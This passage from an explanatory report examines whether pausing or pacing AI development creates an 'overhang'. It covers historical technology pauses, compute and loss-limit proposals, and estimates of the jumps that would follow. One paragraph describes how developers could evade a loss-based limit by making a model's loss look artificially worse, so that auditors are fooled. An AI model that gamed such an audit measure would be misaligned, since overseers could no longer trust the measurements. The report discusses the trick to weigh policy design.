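Even if AI fully returned to the trend after a pause, it would be no more capable than it would have been without the pause. Larsen and colleagues point out that an overhang is therefore worse overall only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

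### Looking for jumps in other technologies

No law has yet stopped AI development for years and then let it resume, so Heninger looked for the same pattern in other technologies. The survey covered several hundred graphs from 21 case studies in an AI Impacts project on sudden technological progress and from a database of 135 technologies that mostly records average cost and quantity produced. Heninger looked for a clear trend that stopped and then quickly returned to its old path. Heninger also checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause, and whether the recovery came from improvements in the input the technology depends on most, such as chips for AI or engines for cars. After also considering technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again, Heninger concluded that there were no good examples of overhang.

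The closest match was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War shifted industry to military work. It rose a little in 1947, to 394 miles an hour, and then hardly moved until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed the jet engine for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and by the end of 1965 the record was about 600 miles an hour. That was slightly below the trend of the 1920s and 1930s, and progress then stalled again.

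This sequence has nearly everything the pause argument requires. But Heninger notes that few people put much money into record-breaking cars, and suspects that in a more important technology somebody would have tried a jet engine sooner. The dates support this, since private buyers could get jet engines fairly easily after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958, but a jet-powered car didn't break the record until five years later.

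Alcohol is a clearer example of a ban that ended. The United States prohibited it from 1920 to 1933, while producers abroad and American industry in general kept improving. Heninger could not find comparable production costs for the years before and after, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. This evidence is weak because the ban ended during the Great Depression, when many people had little money for drink.

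Heninger offers three explanations for the lack of examples:

- **Bans rarely end cleanly.** The political coalition that passed a ban usually still exists when it is due to expire, and the industry that opposes it has less money than before. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. After a conference in 1975, strict guidelines replaced the halt, and the rules have never returned to what they were.
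- **Money and talent leave.** Investors can move their money quickly, and students choose other careers. Investors may come back soon after a ban ends, but researchers who have moved to other fields are harder to recruit again.
- **Demand for the input falls.** Very fast cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so engine makers could ignore a pause in record attempts. Chipmakers depend heavily on AI.

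Since 2023, the last explanation has become stronger for a ban on all AI, which would now slow chip development severely because AI takes so much of the output of chip and memory factories. It has become weaker for a ban on new models alone, which might barely reduce demand for chips because customers would still want the existing models. The second explanation also matters less for companies that can earn money from existing models while they wait.

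Heninger also compares AI with nuclear power. In the 1960s American reactors were getting steadily cheaper to build, but costs then rose as safety rules tightened. People who want looser rules hope to cut costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level, but none of them expects the roughly millionfold drop that the old trend would imply by now. One likely reason is that builders learned to cut costs by building reactors, and they stopped learning when orders stopped. Similarly, a pause would keep AI developers from learning whatever they can learn only by training larger models, and better chips would not make up for that.

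### How many real pauses there were

Only technologies that paused for an outside reason can test the overhang argument, so the several hundred graphs provide much less evidence than their number suggests. Heninger reports that many technologies paused and then grew at a similar or slower rate, but he doesn't report how many of those pauses had an outside cause. The survey discusses only a few such pauses in detail. One of them, in the land speed record, ended in a jump. For Prohibition, the necessary cost data is missing.

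With so few cases, even finding no jumps would show little. If half of all clean pauses led to a jump, two such pauses would still produce no jump a quarter of the time.

Readers of the survey suggested the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as another case. It sharply limited battleship building until the treaty system ended in 1936. The US Navy's tonnage then rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945, according to one dataset. Aircraft had improved greatly in the meantime, and the new fleet relied heavily on aircraft carriers, so one reader saw this as the kind of example Heninger had asked for.

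Heninger then examined tonnage figures for many countries, which seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. After talking to a naval historian, Heninger stopped trusting the dataset, which mixed warships with support ships and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. Any American overhang is also hard to attribute to the earlier treaty, because the United States was fighting a world war by the end of 1941 and would have built a great many ships anyway. The case is therefore weak evidence for or against overhangs.

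The same reader accepted that pauses are rare but thought a jump would be very likely after one. In their view, chips would be cheaper and more specialised by then, companies would have built tools from the AI systems still allowed, and developers would gain access to all of this at once. Heninger's evidence can't rule that out. It gives much stronger support to the claim that governments seldom impose a ban and then lift it completely than to the claim that nothing dramatic would follow if they did. Heninger expects AI progress to resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if the ban ends at all, but still considers a jump plausible.

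### When progress waits for a method

Two technologies had graphs that looked more like an overhang than most, but Heninger set them aside because technical difficulties had caused the pauses, rather than a ban or a war. These cases are still useful for the older version of the overhang argument, in which hardware accumulates because nobody knows how to write the software.

The first is optical cable, which Heninger measured by how much data it can carry and how far. Each new generation of cable improved quickly and then levelled off until engineers found the next design. Most new generations needed one major change. The fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late, but progress was then fast enough to return to the old trend. Particle accelerators improved in similar bursts between 1930 and 2010, each following a new design.

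A technology can stall until someone finds a new method, then improve quickly. Similarly, Cotra and Denain found that the loss in OpenAI's record fell steeply after years of slow progress. However, companies needed time to lay the new cables, and laboratories needed time to build the new accelerators. An AI developer could run a new program on chips it already owned, so a jump of the same size could spread faster. The jump in cable capacity also returned it to the old trend without taking it far above it.

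Heninger found that sudden jumps in technology follow accelerating growth more often than they follow a pause, so the pauses in these records are not typical. People watching AI would therefore probably see some warning of a jump, though not necessarily enough to act on.

Steven Byrnes, whose sceptical account of progress in language models appears in the previous section, argued in 2025 that a new kind of AI could bring a far greater leap. He expects a future learning algorithm that works more like the human brain to need much less compute than language models do. He also thinks it would take only a modest amount of research to get from its first unimpressive versions to systems far beyond human ability. His two views are compatible, because if researchers have mostly been refining one family of algorithms, a much better family may still be undiscovered.

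A rough calculation shows why people take this possibility seriously. Suppose a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second, a common guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. That is about the peak speed of one Nvidia H100. In 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, the brain would perform 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of what outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4. If someone found an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person, the chips already in data centres could train many such systems and run a great many copies. But the calculation leaves out the hundreds of millions of years evolution spent shaping the brain, and a programmer would have to find some substitute for that work.

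The history of neural networks counts against such an abrupt start, since they needed faster chips and more data, which took decades to arrive. A new method may also work well only at large scale, as Davidson notes many do, so a small group with a few chips might discard it after poor test results.

However, a new method's need for scale can also make an overhang larger. Suppose that the method is a tenth as efficient as the old one in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but that its relative efficiency triples with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^22 FLOP, the two methods are nearly equal. At 10^24, the new one is eight times as efficient, and at 10^26 it is 73 times as efficient. Researchers with small machines would have no reason to use it, but a company that already had enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP would become 73 times as efficient as soon as it tried the method at that size.

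The company would probably work up to that size in steps, to avoid wasting an expensive run. If it made the run ten times larger every month, the method would go from about equally efficient to 73 times as efficient in four months. Staff would see the trend, but people outside the company might not know about it until the end.

Byrnes's scenario is more abrupt because it needs so little compute. It would require a method that performs very well on modest hardware almost from the start, and there is no clear precedent for that in neural networks. A sudden gain is more likely to come from a method that looks ordinary in small tests, at a company with enough chips to test it at a larger scale.

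### Proposals to slow development in 2026

By 2026 the debate had moved from stopping AI development to controlling its speed, usually called "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed. It describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. Leicht considers pacing more promising than a pause because developers could go faster or slower depending on how well society was coping.

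A rule that slows AI can still create an overhang, and the kind depends on what the rule restricts. The table gives a simple comparison, assuming that AI companies' stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year (the lower of the two rates in Steve Newman's essay) and that better algorithms cut the compute needed 2.8-fold a year. The jump is the increase in training compute on the day the rule ends, including the effect of any better algorithms developers have saved up.

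| Rule | What accumulates | Jump after one year | Jump after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on new models and AI research, while companies keep buying chips | Hardware | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| Limit on pretraining loss, while research and buying continue | Hardware and algorithms | 9-fold | 85-fold |
| Cap that cuts capabilities research from 66% of compute to 15% | Hardware in other uses | 4.4-fold | 4.4-fold |

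Pachocki proposed the limit on loss alongside the publication of OpenAI's loss record. Davidmanheim (2026) writes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that developers would commit not to cross a limit based on loss and other measurements until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. Further limits would follow.

Kaplan welcomed the idea but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes one concern, that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues make the same objection. These methods would accumulate unused, and a company that broke the agreement, or a rival that stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit progress in pretraining algorithms.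 That would remove most of the algorithmic overhang but leave the hardware overhang, and auditors would have the difficult job of telling which research to forbid.

The 85-fold jump in the table is probably too high, partly because researchers under a loss limit could not test their new methods in the largest runs. They might miss improvements that appear only at that scale, or find after the limit ended that some of their methods failed in runs that large.

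Developers could also keep improving their models through reinforcement learning, which a limit on pretraining loss would not restrict. According to Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Progress made while the limit is in force can't be part of a jump afterwards, so this loophole makes the overhang smaller but also makes the slowdown less effective.

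A company could evade the limit by making its model's loss look worse. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists this among Kaplan's objections and says he thinks it would cost almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z because it would give the correct token a probability of zero. Auditors would notice this, but they might miss a subtler trick.

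The cap in the last row of the table comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Under the proposal, AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, independent auditors would check the figures, and the companies would move compute from capabilities research to other work, such as serving customers and safety research. In the paper's example, the share of a company's compute spent on making AI more capable falls from 66% to 20%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean estimate very roughly that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

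A cap of this kind leaves the company with compute it could redirect to capabilities research. If the company abandoned a 15% cap, it could raise that research's share of compute back to 66% almost at once, a 4.4-fold increase. The factor stays the same however long the cap lasts, because the company's total compute grows at the same rate with or without the cap. New methods should accumulate more slowly than under a loss limit, because researchers would have less compute for experiments. This advantage of the cap is uncertain, because growth models still differ on how much research depends on experiments. If AI researchers could make good progress with very little compute, the cap would slow them less, and they would have more new methods ready when it ended.

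Amodei has proposed a different restriction, under which companies would wait a set number of days after training a leading model before using it for AI research. Larsen and colleagues think that delays in deployment create a capability overhang, because a better model already exists but is not yet in use. A fixed delay limits that overhang. With a 60-day wait, ending the rule would let a company use models up to 60 days newer, whether the rule had lasted one year or five. The jump would still get larger if AI progress sped up, since 60 days would then bring a bigger improvement.

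Governments could also increase safety research without slowing capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its chips between capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the extra chips for safety come from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, so no overhang builds up. When Gan assumes that full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking chips from customers early reduces the chance to 51%. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers it by less than one more percentage point. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody has measured. If safety research mainly needs more time, taking chips from customers would achieve much less.

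When a rule does create an overhang, how it ends matters as much as what it restricts. If a company raised capabilities research from 15% of its compute back to 66% in one day, the compute for that research would jump 4.4-fold. If it had to spread the same change evenly over a year, the increase would be about 13% a month, on top of the normal growth in its stock of chips.
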